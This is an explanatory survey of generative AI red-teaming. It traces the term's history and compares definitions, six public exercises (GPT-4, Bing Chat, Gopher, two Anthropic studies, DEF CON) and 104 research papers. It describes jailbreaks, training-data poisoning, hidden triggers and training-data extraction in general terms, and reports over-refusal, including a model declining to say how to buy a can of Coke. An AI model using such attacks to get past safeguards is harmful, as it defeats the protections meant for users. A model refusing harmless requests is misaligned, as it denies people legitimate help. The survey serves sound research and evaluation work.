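# Surveys of generative AI red-teaming exercises and the inconsistencies they found

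## What AI red teaming means and why its exercises were reviewed

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester might coax a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon or revealing a private credit card number. Since 2022, companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio and other content) have published many such tests, and governments have pointed to them as a way to manage the technology's risks. Academic reviewers then compared the published tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a review from Carnegie Mellon University, found no agreement on what a test should cover or how to judge it. Part of the problem is the term itself, which was used in two other fields before AI.

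### From war games to computer networks

The ideas behind red teaming go back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings, according to histories that Feffer and colleagues cite. The term is newer, and by the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the people who modelled Soviet behaviour, while a "blue team" represented the United States. The red team had to reason as a specific opponent would, so its usefulness depended on how well it understood that opponent.

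Complaints that the term "red teaming" covers different things, with uneven results, are older than generative AI. The Defense Science Board identified several types of red team in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* and called the US Defense Department's record of using them "mixed at best".

Computer security borrowed the term next. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team in its security glossary as a group with permission to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. The team aims to improve the organisation's security by showing the damage a successful attack would do and which defences work. NIST defines a related practice, penetration testing, as testing in which assessors try to get round or defeat a system's security features, typically under set constraints.

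Suppose a bank wants to know whether its payment system is secure. Penetration testers look for holes in the system and list them for the bank. A red team imitates a particular attacker, such as a criminal gang with some money and no inside help that wants to move funds abroad. The team might phone an employee to ask for a password and never attack the payment software directly. It also finds out whether anyone at the bank notices. Under the federal security control reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA 8.2*, red team exercises also go beyond penetration testing because they examine how well an organisation can defend itself, and they may include deception by email, by telephone or in person. Before either kind of test, the client and testers normally agree on rules of engagement, which cover the scope of the test, the actions it permits, the testers' legal protection and the reporting of results.

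The two overlap somewhat. NIST lists seven definitions of penetration testing from different publications, and in one of them testers mimic real-world attacks with the tools that actual attackers use. A red team is still distinctive because it begins with a particular adversary. Security specialists describe that adversary in a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, with what resources and why. Feffer and colleagues draw this contrast and repeat a warning from the older literature that red teaming is not an audit. People who think they are being audited may share less about their weaknesses.

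### The move to generative AI

AI red teams existed for several years before the current generation of models, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, notes in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025). The term became prominent with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to typed requests, or prompts. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually 41, to test GPT-4. Microsoft had its own specialists test the same model that autumn, before building it into Bing Chat. Both accounts appear in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the two companies. The paper also describes a Google DeepMind case that involved hardly any human testers, in which one language model wrote questions to provoke another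 and a scoring model picked out the harmful replies.

Each of these was an exercise, meaning one bounded red-teaming activity with its own testers, target and period. The target artifact is the thing being tested, which can be a base model (one with little or no training to refuse harmful requests), a safety-trained model, or a whole product with filters and other safeguards around the model. Microsoft's work on GPT-4 and Bing Chat had two target artifacts, as the specialists first probed the model without any safeguards added by Microsoft and then probed the chat application with safeguards in place. Team composition means whether the testers are chosen experts, crowdworkers or visitors to an event, or other AI models.

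The largest public exercise of the period took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. The White House co-hosted it. In a later article, CSET asked what "red-teaming" meant in this setting. Participants typed prompts to try to get a model, for instance, to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or to reveal a fake credit card number that the organisers had planted. Much prompting of this sort aims at a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse.

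CSET argued that testing a model with prompts is narrower than red teaming in cybersecurity. A cyber red team copies a real attack by breaking into a system or simulating damage to it. Someone who types prompts into a chatbot may do no hacking, and the activity is more like stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits to see what fails. Prompting also leaves out other kinds of attack, such as stealing a model, extracting data through a program connected to it, or corrupting the data it learns from, and it excludes AI systems that don't take written instructions. CSET described prompt-based testing as focused more on safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) than on security (defence against malicious actors). It did not say that every company worked this way. Google had described attacks that copy a model or plant a hidden trigger in it, and NVIDIA had included tabletop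 exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure.

For some threats, prompting is the realistic attack, so a test limited to prompts is not necessarily too narrow. A member of the public who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot usually has only a text box, and a tester typing into the same box copies that adversary quite closely. To resemble cyber red teaming, though, the test must specify this adversary and use testers with similar skills and time.

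AI red teaming tends to use fewer means of attack than cybersecurity red teaming but to look for more kinds of harm, including harms that need no attacker, such as a biased answer to an innocent question. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that the practice involves adversarial methods, but CSET also noted that some researchers think it need not involve imitating an adversary. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but in generative AI has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models, with too little attention to what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact.

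### Definitions in industry and government

As early as October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged a "lack of clarity" about how to define AI red teaming and which approaches it included. It defined the practice as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure, and treated it as a broad "umbrella" for a range of techniques. In the same paper, the developer Anthropic described red teaming as "more art than science". These statements carry more weight than they would from a critic because they come from the companies that ran the exercises.

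On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which gave the term an official US government definition. The order defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. It adds that dedicated teams most often do the work, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

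The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* explains that the order directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming tests and required companies that developed the most powerful models to report their results to the federal government. This wording mattered because those companies needed to know which of their tests counted as red teaming.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry still has the same wording as the first sentence of the order's definition, and cites a NIST publication as its source. The entry omits the second sentence, so it doesn't mention adversarial methods or particular harms. Read literally, the remaining text would cover engineers who work with a developer to check,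 by a set procedure, whether a translation program can handle long sentences, which few people would call red teaming.

Other federal bodies use other wording. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, includes both of the order's sentences. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the practice as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems and treats it as one part of ordinary software testing. Microsoft's test of Bing Chat fits NIST's definition but not CISA's, because the more than 50 specialists who carried it out were Microsoft's own.

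An international definition may settle some of this. In April 2025, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, registered a joint project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, whose scope includes definitions, methods and reporting procedures (ISO/IEC, 2025). *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the testing company SGS, still listed it as under development in January 2026.

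### What the definitions leave open

Feffer and colleagues asked what a developer would still need to know to carry out red teaming under the order's definition. Most of their questions apply equally to the surviving wording and to the industry's.

- Which harms should the testers look for? An insulting reply and usable help with a biological weapon are both harmful outputs, and finding them calls for different tests.
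- Who should the testers be, and how much time and money should they have? A biologist with weeks to spare will find different faults from a conference visitor with a short turn at a laptop.
- What access should they get? Some testers see only the chat window that customers see. Others get a version without safeguards, or the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour.
- What counts as success? One bad answer may be enough, or the testers may need to show how often bad answers occur.
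- What should the developer report afterwards, and to whom?

The way testers measure success can change a result by a factor of ten. A common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test goals that count as having produced the unwanted behaviour. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of ten forbidden goals, and five attempts succeed, each on a different goal. The attack success rate is 5 per cent if they count attempts and 50 per cent if they count goals.

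These gaps prompted the reviews. Regulators had begun to write red teaming into their rules, and Feffer and colleagues wanted to know whether it was concrete enough to support a legal requirement or was "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". To find out, they looked at what people had done when they said they were red teaming.

### Three separate claims

Critics of AI red teaming make three claims that are easy to run together:

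1. The term covers many different activities.
2. These activities share no common practice.
3. To cite them as proof of safety is security theater, meaning a measure that reassures people without a matching gain in safety.

The easiest of these claims to show is that the term "red teaming" covers many activities. A handful of dissimilar examples is enough, and the Frontier Model Forum's cases are nearly enough by themselves. This breadth is not a fault in itself, since "surgery" covers both knee operations and heart transplants, and surgeons have settled procedures for each.

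The best evidence that a common practice is missing comes from comparing exercises that have the same purpose but differ in ways the purpose doesn't explain. Reviewers also depend on what developers choose to publish, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use methods they have not disclosed. An omission from a public report is therefore weaker evidence about what a company did than about what it reports. The CSET workshop gives some further support for the view that a common practice is missing, because its participants came from government and companies as well as universities. CSET reports that they acknowledged there were no best practices for red teaming at the time. They also found that people often use "red teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do.

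The charge of security theater concerns how people use an exercise, and it could be true even if every tester followed the same handbook. Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one shows only that these testers did not find a weakness with the access and time they had. For this reason, CSET describes red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, and notes that people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

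An exercise that nobody could repeat may still turn up a real flaw, which the developer then fixes. OpenAI reported through the Frontier Model Forum that it had reduced the risk in many of the areas its GPT-4 testers identified, and added that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. This is the company's own account, but if it is accurate, the testing did some good and OpenAI did not oversell it. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do effective red teaming in private, but they object to presenting red teaming, as publicly defined, as the answer to every possible risk.

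## Six public exercises compared

Feffer and colleagues searched for company reports and news stories about recent red teaming and chose six cases: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, DeepMind's tests of its language model Gopher, two exercises at Anthropic, and the public event at DEF CON in August 2023. (The paper also covers 104 research papers and public comments to NIST.) They asked questions about each case under five headings: the definition of red teaming in use, the target artifact, the threat model, the testers and the outcome. The executive order's definition had left many of these questions open. Others were about when in the model's life the test took place, which risks the organisers might have missed, and how else they had evaluated the model.

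Two of the authors then worked independently through notes on the cases and drew out common themes.

### What each exercise involved

The companies behind Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Gopher gave short accounts of those exercises through the Frontier Model Forum. The people who ran the other three exercises wrote fuller reports. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's first exercise, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes the company's second, and *Generative Red Team Recap* (AI Village) describes the one at DEF CON.

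| Exercise | Goal | Target artifact | Testers | Time | Access | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Find as many risks as possible, then test priority features | GPT-4, then the Bing Chat application | More than 20 in-house specialists, then more than 50 | Weekly sprints in the second round | Without Microsoft's safeguards, then with them | Summary, no examples of harmful output |
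| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Find risks in many fields | Early versions of GPT-4 | 41 outside experts | More than six months, including work on fixes | With and without safeguards still in development | Some examples |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Find offensive replies, leaked data and bias automatically | A version of Gopher prompted to hold conversations | Another language model | Depended on computing power and number of prompts | Full access to the model's parameters | Some examples |
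| Anthropic, 2022 | Find, measure and reduce harmful replies | Twelve research models | 324 crowdworkers | About 30 minutes or less per task, with repeats allowed | Chat window | All 38,961 attacks |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Judge whether a model could help someone cause biological harm | An unnamed Anthropic model | Biosecurity experts | More than 150 hours over six months | Secure interface without the public safeguards | General findings only |
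| DEF CON, 2023 | Find flaws and train new testers | Eight language models, with makers' names hidden | About 2,200 visitors | 50-minute sessions | Chat window on supplied laptops | Participation figures, then a report in 2024 |

Microsoft's first team included lawyers, policy staff, engineers and security researchers. It also gave a few national-security specialists access to GPT-4 and interviewed them about what they saw. The second team tested a different set of features and risks each week and found risks that the first had missed. Microsoft used the teams' examples as seeds for the larger sets of test questions it needed to measure how often a problem occurred. Feffer and colleagues note that some of the early work was closer to learning what the base model could do than to stress testing it.

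OpenAI first tested the areas it guessed were most dangerous and changed its plan as results came in. Its experts' fields ranged from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The figure of more than six months covers both the red teaming and the use of the results to improve the model, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models*, so it doesn't show how long the experts spent testing.

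DeepMind tried several ways to make its question-writing model a better attacker. Some versions had no training for the task. Others learned from questions that had already drawn a bad reply, or through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. According to the company, these methods produced harder questions without much loss of variety.

People still shaped what the automated attacker could find. Feffer and colleagues point out that automated exercises of this type rely on a classifier to identify offensive replies, and that it is trained on existing data such as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set, which contains about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots. If the crowdworkers never tried a certain kind of offence, the classifier may not recognise it, however many questions the attacking model generates.

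The DEF CON event was a capture-the-flag contest, in which players pick challenges from a board and earn points for solving them. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that players sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations over two and a half days, or about eight conversations per person. The event was meant to find flaws, but Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury wrote in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* that they also built it to increase the number of people who know how to evaluate language models, which a contest can do even if it finds nothing new to the companies.

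### Rounds, teams and reporting

Feffer and colleagues count four of the six exercises as having a single round, while Microsoft and OpenAI tested repeatedly and used early results to decide where to look next. Depending on the definition of a round, one of the four, Anthropic's 2022 study, could reasonably be considered to have two. Crowdworkers attacked one set of models, Anthropic used the results to build safer models, and crowdworkers then attacked those too.

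Broad goals were more common than narrow ones. Organisers can't list every way a general-purpose model might cause harm, so they often asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general and hoped that different people would look in different places. Feffer and colleagues found that testers didn't always do so, especially when they had little time.

They sorted the testers into three kinds of team:

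- Handpicked experts, from inside or outside the company, usually had open-ended assignments with few limits on time or computing power. Some could use versions of a model without its safeguards.
- Crowds worked in short blocks and could reach the model only through an interface that the organisers controlled.
- Language models could ask questions on a scale that people couldn't match. This approach usually needed full access to the parameters of the model under test.

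The time available to these teams is hard to compare because the reported figures measure different things. Members of crowds spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas the figure for two of the expert exercises, on GPT-4 and at Anthropic, is six to seven months of red teaming before release. The first figure is the length of a task and the second is a span of calendar time, so a panel of experts who met once a week for half a year would also count as six months.

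Organisers also published very different amounts. Feffer and colleagues found specific examples of harmful output in three of the six cases. The 2022 Anthropic study came with a full dataset, while OpenAI and DeepMind published selections. The DEF CON organisers issued a transparency report after the 2023 posts that the review cites, and its executive summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

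Some details should stay private, such as a way a company has found to get weapons advice from a public model. Costs don't raise the same concern, but none of the exercises reported them in full. Ganguli and colleagues came closest, estimating in an appendix that crowdworkers' pay came to at least $60,000 and the full cost, including engineers and computing, to at least ten times that. Feffer and colleagues consider such figures fairly safe to publish. The figures would help outside groups work out whether they could afford a similar test, and help companies decide where to spend.

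Every exercise found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The organisers proposed or made fixes, but for public models they often gave few details, so outsiders couldn't easily judge whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the choice of testers matters, because a company's own staff may hesitate to recommend blocking a product, and outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to do it.

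### One company, two exercises

Anthropic's two exercises were less than a year apart, and the company called both of them red teaming. They had little else in common.

In the 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They told the workers to chat with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". After each message, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end of each conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left the definition of "harmful" to the workers.

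The workers talked to one of twelve models without knowing which. The models came in three sizes of four types: a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and two with stronger protection. To build the two protected types, the researchers used the workers' choices to train a model that scored replies for harmlessness. One protected type wrote 16 replies and showed only the two with the best scores. The other was trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that scored well.

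Only the models trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack at larger sizes. The models that discarded their worst replies were the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers thought this was partly because these models gave evasive answers. The study compared training methods, and it was as much a way to collect training data as a test. Nearly half of the 38,961 attacks went to the largest model with the protective prompt, because the researchers needed its replies to train the scoring model.

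Anthropic began the 2023 exercise by working with biosecurity experts on a threat model. They decided which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be. Anthropic then taught the experts to jailbreak the model and gave them a version without the public model's protective monitoring. A single alarming answer was not enough to show a danger, since building a biological weapon takes many correct steps in a row.

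The experts found that the model rarely gave accurate, detailed, expert-level information in most areas, but did so more often in others. Anthropic judged that the model's help to a malicious person was probably small at the time and growing fairly fast. The company changed its training, added filters, briefed governments and other laboratories, and kept the details private.

The two exercises also defined success in incompatible ways. In 2022, an attack counted as successful if the crowdworker thought it was. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, they and the original workers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some workers asked how to make bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues admit they didn't know whether these workers could tell a correct answer from nonsense. In the 2023 exercise, the experts' main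 job was to judge whether answers were correct.

The experts found deeper problems even though the crowdworkers probably spent more time in total. The crowdworkers made their 38,961 attacks in tasks of five conversations each, or nearly 7,800 tasks. They could complete at least two tasks an hour, so they worked for at most about 3,900 hours. To finish in 150 hours, the minimum Anthropic gives for the experts, they would have needed to complete a task every 70 seconds. Some individuals also put in a lot of time, with about 50 people making 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The crowd lacked knowledge of biology and a reason to pursue one difficult question for weeks.

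This contrast is good evidence that "red teaming" covers many activities. It is weaker evidence that there is no shared practice, because the two exercises had different purposes, which explain most of the differences. A company that wants thousands of varied conversations to train on should hire crowdworkers, and one worried about biological weapons should hire biologists. Anthropic acknowledged the difference in its 2023 post, which mentions the crowdworker research and says that specialised areas need much more time and expertise. But when someone else reports only that Anthropic "red-teamed" a model, readers can't tell which exercise is meant.

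Comparing Microsoft's exercise with OpenAI's is a better test of whether a common practice exists. Both companies examined the same underlying model at around the same time, used experts, and wanted to find a broad range of risks before release. Even so, OpenAI relied on outsiders and published examples of what they found, while Microsoft relied mostly on its own staff and published a summary. Microsoft tested a finished product, Bing Chat, and OpenAI tested a model, GPT-4, which may justify some differences in the testing but doesn't obviously justify the difference in reporting.

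Anthropic's later work on biology added controlled studies. In 2023 the company had proposed measuring how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* describes small studies along similar lines, in which some novices had a model and others did not. Researchers can use this comparison to measure how much difference the model made, which they could not do with the expert sessions of 2023. The model gave the novices some help, but even the best plan written with it contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail. Expert red teaming continued alongside these studies and reached mixed conclusions.

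### Why crowds stayed with easy attacks

Feffer and colleagues argue that time limits led crowds to test risks where an attack could succeed quickly, so more complicated risks may have gone untested. The argument fits DEF CON well, where each visitor had 50 minutes, a board of challenges and a score to improve. Spending the whole session on a hard problem might earn no points, whereas AI Village reports that a player could solve the "bad math" and "credit card" challenges with a single message on every model. It advised future organisers to limit the length of conversations in the easier challenges, so that players would have to try several approaches instead of prolonging one conversation until an attack worked.

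The limit of one task per visitor was less strict than Feffer and colleagues' review states. JD Supra's *DefCon Chronicles* reports that some people queued again, some of them many times, and repeats a rumour that the three winners were among them.

Time explains the 2022 study less well, even though Feffer and colleagues cite it as their example. Its Mechanical Turk workers could take on as many tasks as they liked and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some used a template to ask for an insulting term for one group after another, each beginning with a different letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, which rewarded finishing more tasks per hour.

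Workers' pay also didn't depend on whether an attack worked. Hate speech and offensive language were among the most common themes in the sample that reviewers labelled, yet attempts to elicit offensive language seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on violence. Workers apparently favoured attacks that were easy to write over those most likely to succeed. Paying them by the hour might have changed that, though giving them more time would not have. The researchers paid their reviewers by the hour, on the advice of content-moderation professionals who warned that quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material.

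The dataset has gaps. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code from the models, although the models had learned from computer code as well as ordinary text. The data also has no attacks that ask the model to play a malicious character, which Anthropic's staff found in informal testing could make a model trained to refuse produce offensive text. The crowd did produce two small clusters of clever attempts, one to obtain misinformation and one about cruelty to animals.

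Feffer and colleagues point out that none of the six exercises tried a crowd with more resources and looser instructions. They expect such a crowd would explore more widely, but it would need experts to judge the answers.

### How much six cases can show

The six exercises are not a representative sample of the industry, and Feffer and colleagues, who found them through news and company reports, don't claim that they are. Microsoft appears once in the review, yet *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that the company had red-teamed more than 100 generative AI products. The public cases can establish that large differences exist, but a count such as three of six is not a reliable estimate of how common a practice is.

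The cases aren't fully independent either. Microsoft and OpenAI tested the same model. Anthropic ran two of the exercises and supplied a model for a third, at DEF CON. The organisers of that exercise had used the 2022 Anthropic paper to explain their idea to the conference. The lack of agreement looks more serious if people who read each other's work and share models still differ this much. But cases from such a small circle leave out most of the organisations that test AI.

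Some of the review's labels are misleading. It lists the 2022 study as a test of "Claude 1", which suggests a single product, but the workers attacked twelve research models, including some with no safety training. It lists the 2023 exercise as a test of "Claude 2", although Anthropic's post refers only to "our model". A reader who trusted these labels might think Anthropic had tested two generations of a chatbot in different ways, and compare the results. The labels are vague about the target artifact, a fault the review itself criticizes, but its main findings don't depend on them.

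The finding about releases deserves the most caution. People write reports and news stories about models that companies launch, so a search of this kind could easily miss a model that a company abandoned after a bad test. The finding also means less for the 2022 study, which compared training methods, and for the DEF CON exercise, whose organisers had no authority over the companies' products. That leaves very few exercises in which testers could plausibly have stopped a launch.

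All six cases date from 2023 or earlier, and an event can change while keeping its name. In 2024 the DEF CON organisers held a second "Generative Red Team", which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes as less flashy and more procedural. Participants used a shared software framework to practise reporting flaws in one model, instead of looking for prompts that would produce embarrassing output from several.

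### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues base their best-known criticism on these cases. Each exercise covered only some risks, and the choice of testers influenced which ones. Without a reporting standard, outsiders often can't tell what the testers left out or whether the company fixed the problems they found. Feffer and colleagues say that using red teaming as a stamp of approval to quiet every regulatory concern "verges on security theater".

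The argument is sound, but it applies only to people who use red teaming in this way, and the six exercises offer few examples. Microsoft said through the Frontier Model Forum that its weekly sprints were no replacement for larger-scale measurement. Ganguli and colleagues call their own data incomplete. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Bajema (2024), in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI*, that red teaming was a good starting point but far from "a panacea", the word Feffer and colleagues use for the view they reject. The argument fits public debate better, since a politician or press officer can mention that a model was tested and leave out the reservations. Showing that this happens regularly would require collecting such statements, which a comparison of six exercises doesn't do.

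The paper acknowledges that companies may test well in private, and that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent" idea, a loose heading under which people with different skills can work on the harms of generative AI. It offers a bank of questions for organisers as a first step towards something more precise.

Most importantly, they concede that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The organisers had already evaluated their models in other ways, such as automatic scoring for toxic language, ratings by people and sets of factual questions. The 2022 Anthropic study shows how such methods can mislead. In earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts, telling a model to be helpful, honest and harmless had made its output much less toxic. But when crowdworkers attacked the same kind of model, Ganguli and colleagues found no clear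 difference between models with and without that instruction. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less hostile than those written by people trying to make the model misbehave.

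## Reviews that count and classify research papers

Six public exercises are a small sample, so Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. The papers show a wider range of methods, but this variety is weaker evidence about everyday practice than it first appears. Researchers publish a method because it is new, while a company may run the same test every week and never write it up.

### How Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers

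Feffer and colleagues searched five sites, including Google Scholar and arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Their keywords were "red-teaming", "ai red-teaming", "jailbreak" and "llm jailbreak". They added papers they already knew and others they found by following references.

They had asked about testers, resources and reporting for the six exercises. They sorted the papers only by type of risk and by approach, because researchers wrote mainly about these and less about who did the testing or the resources it required.

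A dissentive risk is one whose definition or seriousness people may dispute. Examples include hate speech and instructions for building a bomb, which some people may accept in some contexts. A consentive risk is one people agree on, so a properly working system should never produce the output. Examples include leaked private information, insecure code and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Some papers covered both types. Two covered neither because they proposed methods in which testers first work out what counts as a harmful output.

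The four approaches, with the reviewers' own names in brackets, are:

- **Manual testing** ("brute-force"): people write or collect the inputs and judge the outputs themselves.
- **Manual testing aided by AI** ("brute-force + AI"): an AI model writes test inputs, looks for errors in the outputs, or does both.
- **Algorithmic search**: a program starts with one prompt and keeps changing it until something goes wrong.
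- **Attack on a chosen component** ("targeted attack"): researchers pick one part of a system, such as its training data or its handling of certain languages, and aim at that.

| Approach | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual testing | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Manual testing aided by AI | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
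| Attack on a chosen component | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| **Total** | **69** | **19** | **14** | **2** | **104** |

The largest group, manual testing aided by AI, is broader than its name suggests. It includes DeepMind's test of Gopher, which hardly involved human testers, and a test of a language model that might one day guide visitors round a virtual museum. It also includes papers whose main contribution is a defence. In one, Zhu and colleagues correct wrong labels in datasets that developers use to train safer models.

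### What they inferred

Feffer and colleagues concluded that the papers don't agree on a definition of red teaming or on what an attacker can do. DeepMind's researchers, like many others, assumed an attacker who can only type prompts. Other researchers assumed someone who can corrupt a model's training data, or who has enough computing power to search for effective prompts automatically. Still others assumed an attacker who can run two copies of a model, one with safety training and one without.

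The testers also varied, and included crowdworkers, entrants in a prompt-hacking competition, the researchers themselves and people who attacked models for fun. Some writers want more diverse testers, while others warn that "diversity" rarely has a clear meaning. Feffer and colleagues suggest defining it in relation to the risk being tested. For instance, testing how a model behaves in a less common language requires people who speak it.

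The papers also disagreed on whose values decide what is harmful. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, to measure whether models conform to Chinese values. Weidinger and colleagues point out that other evaluations may reflect the values of the English-speaking or Western world.

Developers rarely responded in public to the weaknesses that researchers found, and most of the weaknesses persisted. Feffer and colleagues describe one rare exception. Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, and OpenAI changed the product and its terms of use. It did so only after their paper appeared, 90 days after they first told the company. The review's claim covers only public responses, so other developers may have made repairs without announcing them.

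The review counts papers only by risk and approach. It gives examples of how papers differ on attackers, testers, values and follow-up, but doesn't measure how common those differences are.

Some of the differences also have good reasons. A member of the public who uses a chatbot can only type prompts, whereas someone who downloads a model can alter its parameters, so papers about these two kinds of user should assume different attackers. The disagreement would be more troubling if papers about the same kind of user assumed different abilities without explaining why, but the counts don't show whether that happens. Feffer and colleagues suggest only that guidelines might ask researchers to state and defend what they assume about the attacker.

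### How the search terms shaped the counts

Part of the variety comes from the reviewers' decision to search for "jailbreak". They say they included jailbreak research because its techniques are "similar in spirit" to those of AI red teams. That makes sense for a survey of attacks, but it undermines the review's claim that researchers and practitioners tried numerous approaches and "have all described them as red-teaming". A researcher who writes about jailbreaks may never have called the work red teaming.

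The papers' titles give a rough idea of how much this matters. Of the 104 titles, 20 contain some form of "red teaming", another 32 contain some form of "jailbreak" but not "red teaming", and 52 contain neither. A narrow survey of red teaming would probably not include some of those 52, such as a 2020 collection of prompts for measuring how often language models produce toxic text.

The 20 papers with "red teaming" in the title still cover all four approaches and all four categories of risk, but their balance differs from that of the full sample. Twelve use manual testing aided by AI, five use algorithmic search and two use manual testing. Only one attacks a chosen component, compared with 28 in the full sample. Titles are a crude guide, since a paper may use the term only in its text, and 20 papers are too few for reliable percentages. Still, these counts suggest that Feffer and colleagues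 are right that researchers apply "red teaming" to quite different activities, but that the full table exaggerates the range.

Other reviews have set their scope differently. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which reviews 228 manual exercises and automated methods, left "jailbreak" out of its search terms and excluded fixed jailbreak templates.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews how researchers decide that an attack has worked. Its selection rule would remove other parts of Feffer and colleagues' sample. Its two authors included red teaming of language models by any technique, including the construction of jailbreak prompts, but excluded papers mainly about models that handle images and papers about safety risks in generated code. They kept 76 of the 433 papers they found. Insecure code is one of Feffer and colleagues' main examples of consentive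 risk, so applying this rule to their 104 papers would reduce the number on consentive risk without any change in the research.

### Disputed and agreed harms

The search for "jailbreak" also raised the share of papers that deal only with dissentive risk. Of the 34 papers with some form of the word in the title (two of which also have "red teaming"), 30 deal only with dissentive risk. Of the other 70, 39 do. Without the jailbreak papers, the share falls from about two-thirds to a little over half.

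This is partly because jailbreaks target whatever developers have chosen to block, which includes many things that people judge differently, such as violent stories or crude jokes.

Feffer and colleagues go further and say that "undue effort" has gone into dissentive risk. They give three reasons:

1. The outputs may be acceptable in some contexts.
2. Attempts to prevent them have made models refuse harmless requests. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, a model would not provide information on buying a can of Coke.
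3. Work on disputed harms takes attention away from harms that are never acceptable.

The point about harmless requests is the most persuasive because it concerns a drawback that researchers can measure. The rest of the argument depends on a value judgement, since people may disagree about what counts as a harm and still have good reason to study it. Hate speech is hard to define partly because it matters to so many people. A count of papers also doesn't measure effort, since one paper may take much longer than another.

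The dissentive and consentive categories don't separate serious harms from minor ones. Feffer and colleagues place requests for bomb instructions, and even for a plan to destroy humanity, under dissentive risk. Some supposedly consentive harms depend on context. A computer security teacher may want an example of insecure code, and a company may send its staff fake phishing messages as training. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity exercise would be difficult to place in either category, because almost everyone agrees that a biological attack would be terrible, but the danger of a particular answer depends on its accuracy and what the person asking already knows. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the two types are ends of a spectrum and that they used a binary division to organise the papers.

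They also explain why so many papers include questions about bombs, and the explanation weakens their own complaint. Bomb-making information is available on Wikipedia and even in popular fiction, so researchers who use the question aren't necessarily worried about the answer. They ask because developers say their models should refuse, and a reply shows that the safeguard can fail. Many papers classified as dissentive may therefore be studies of whether safeguards work. A method that gets round a refusal to discuss bombs might also get round a refusal to write a phishing message, in which case the research would be relevant to consentive risk too.

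### The same field under other headings

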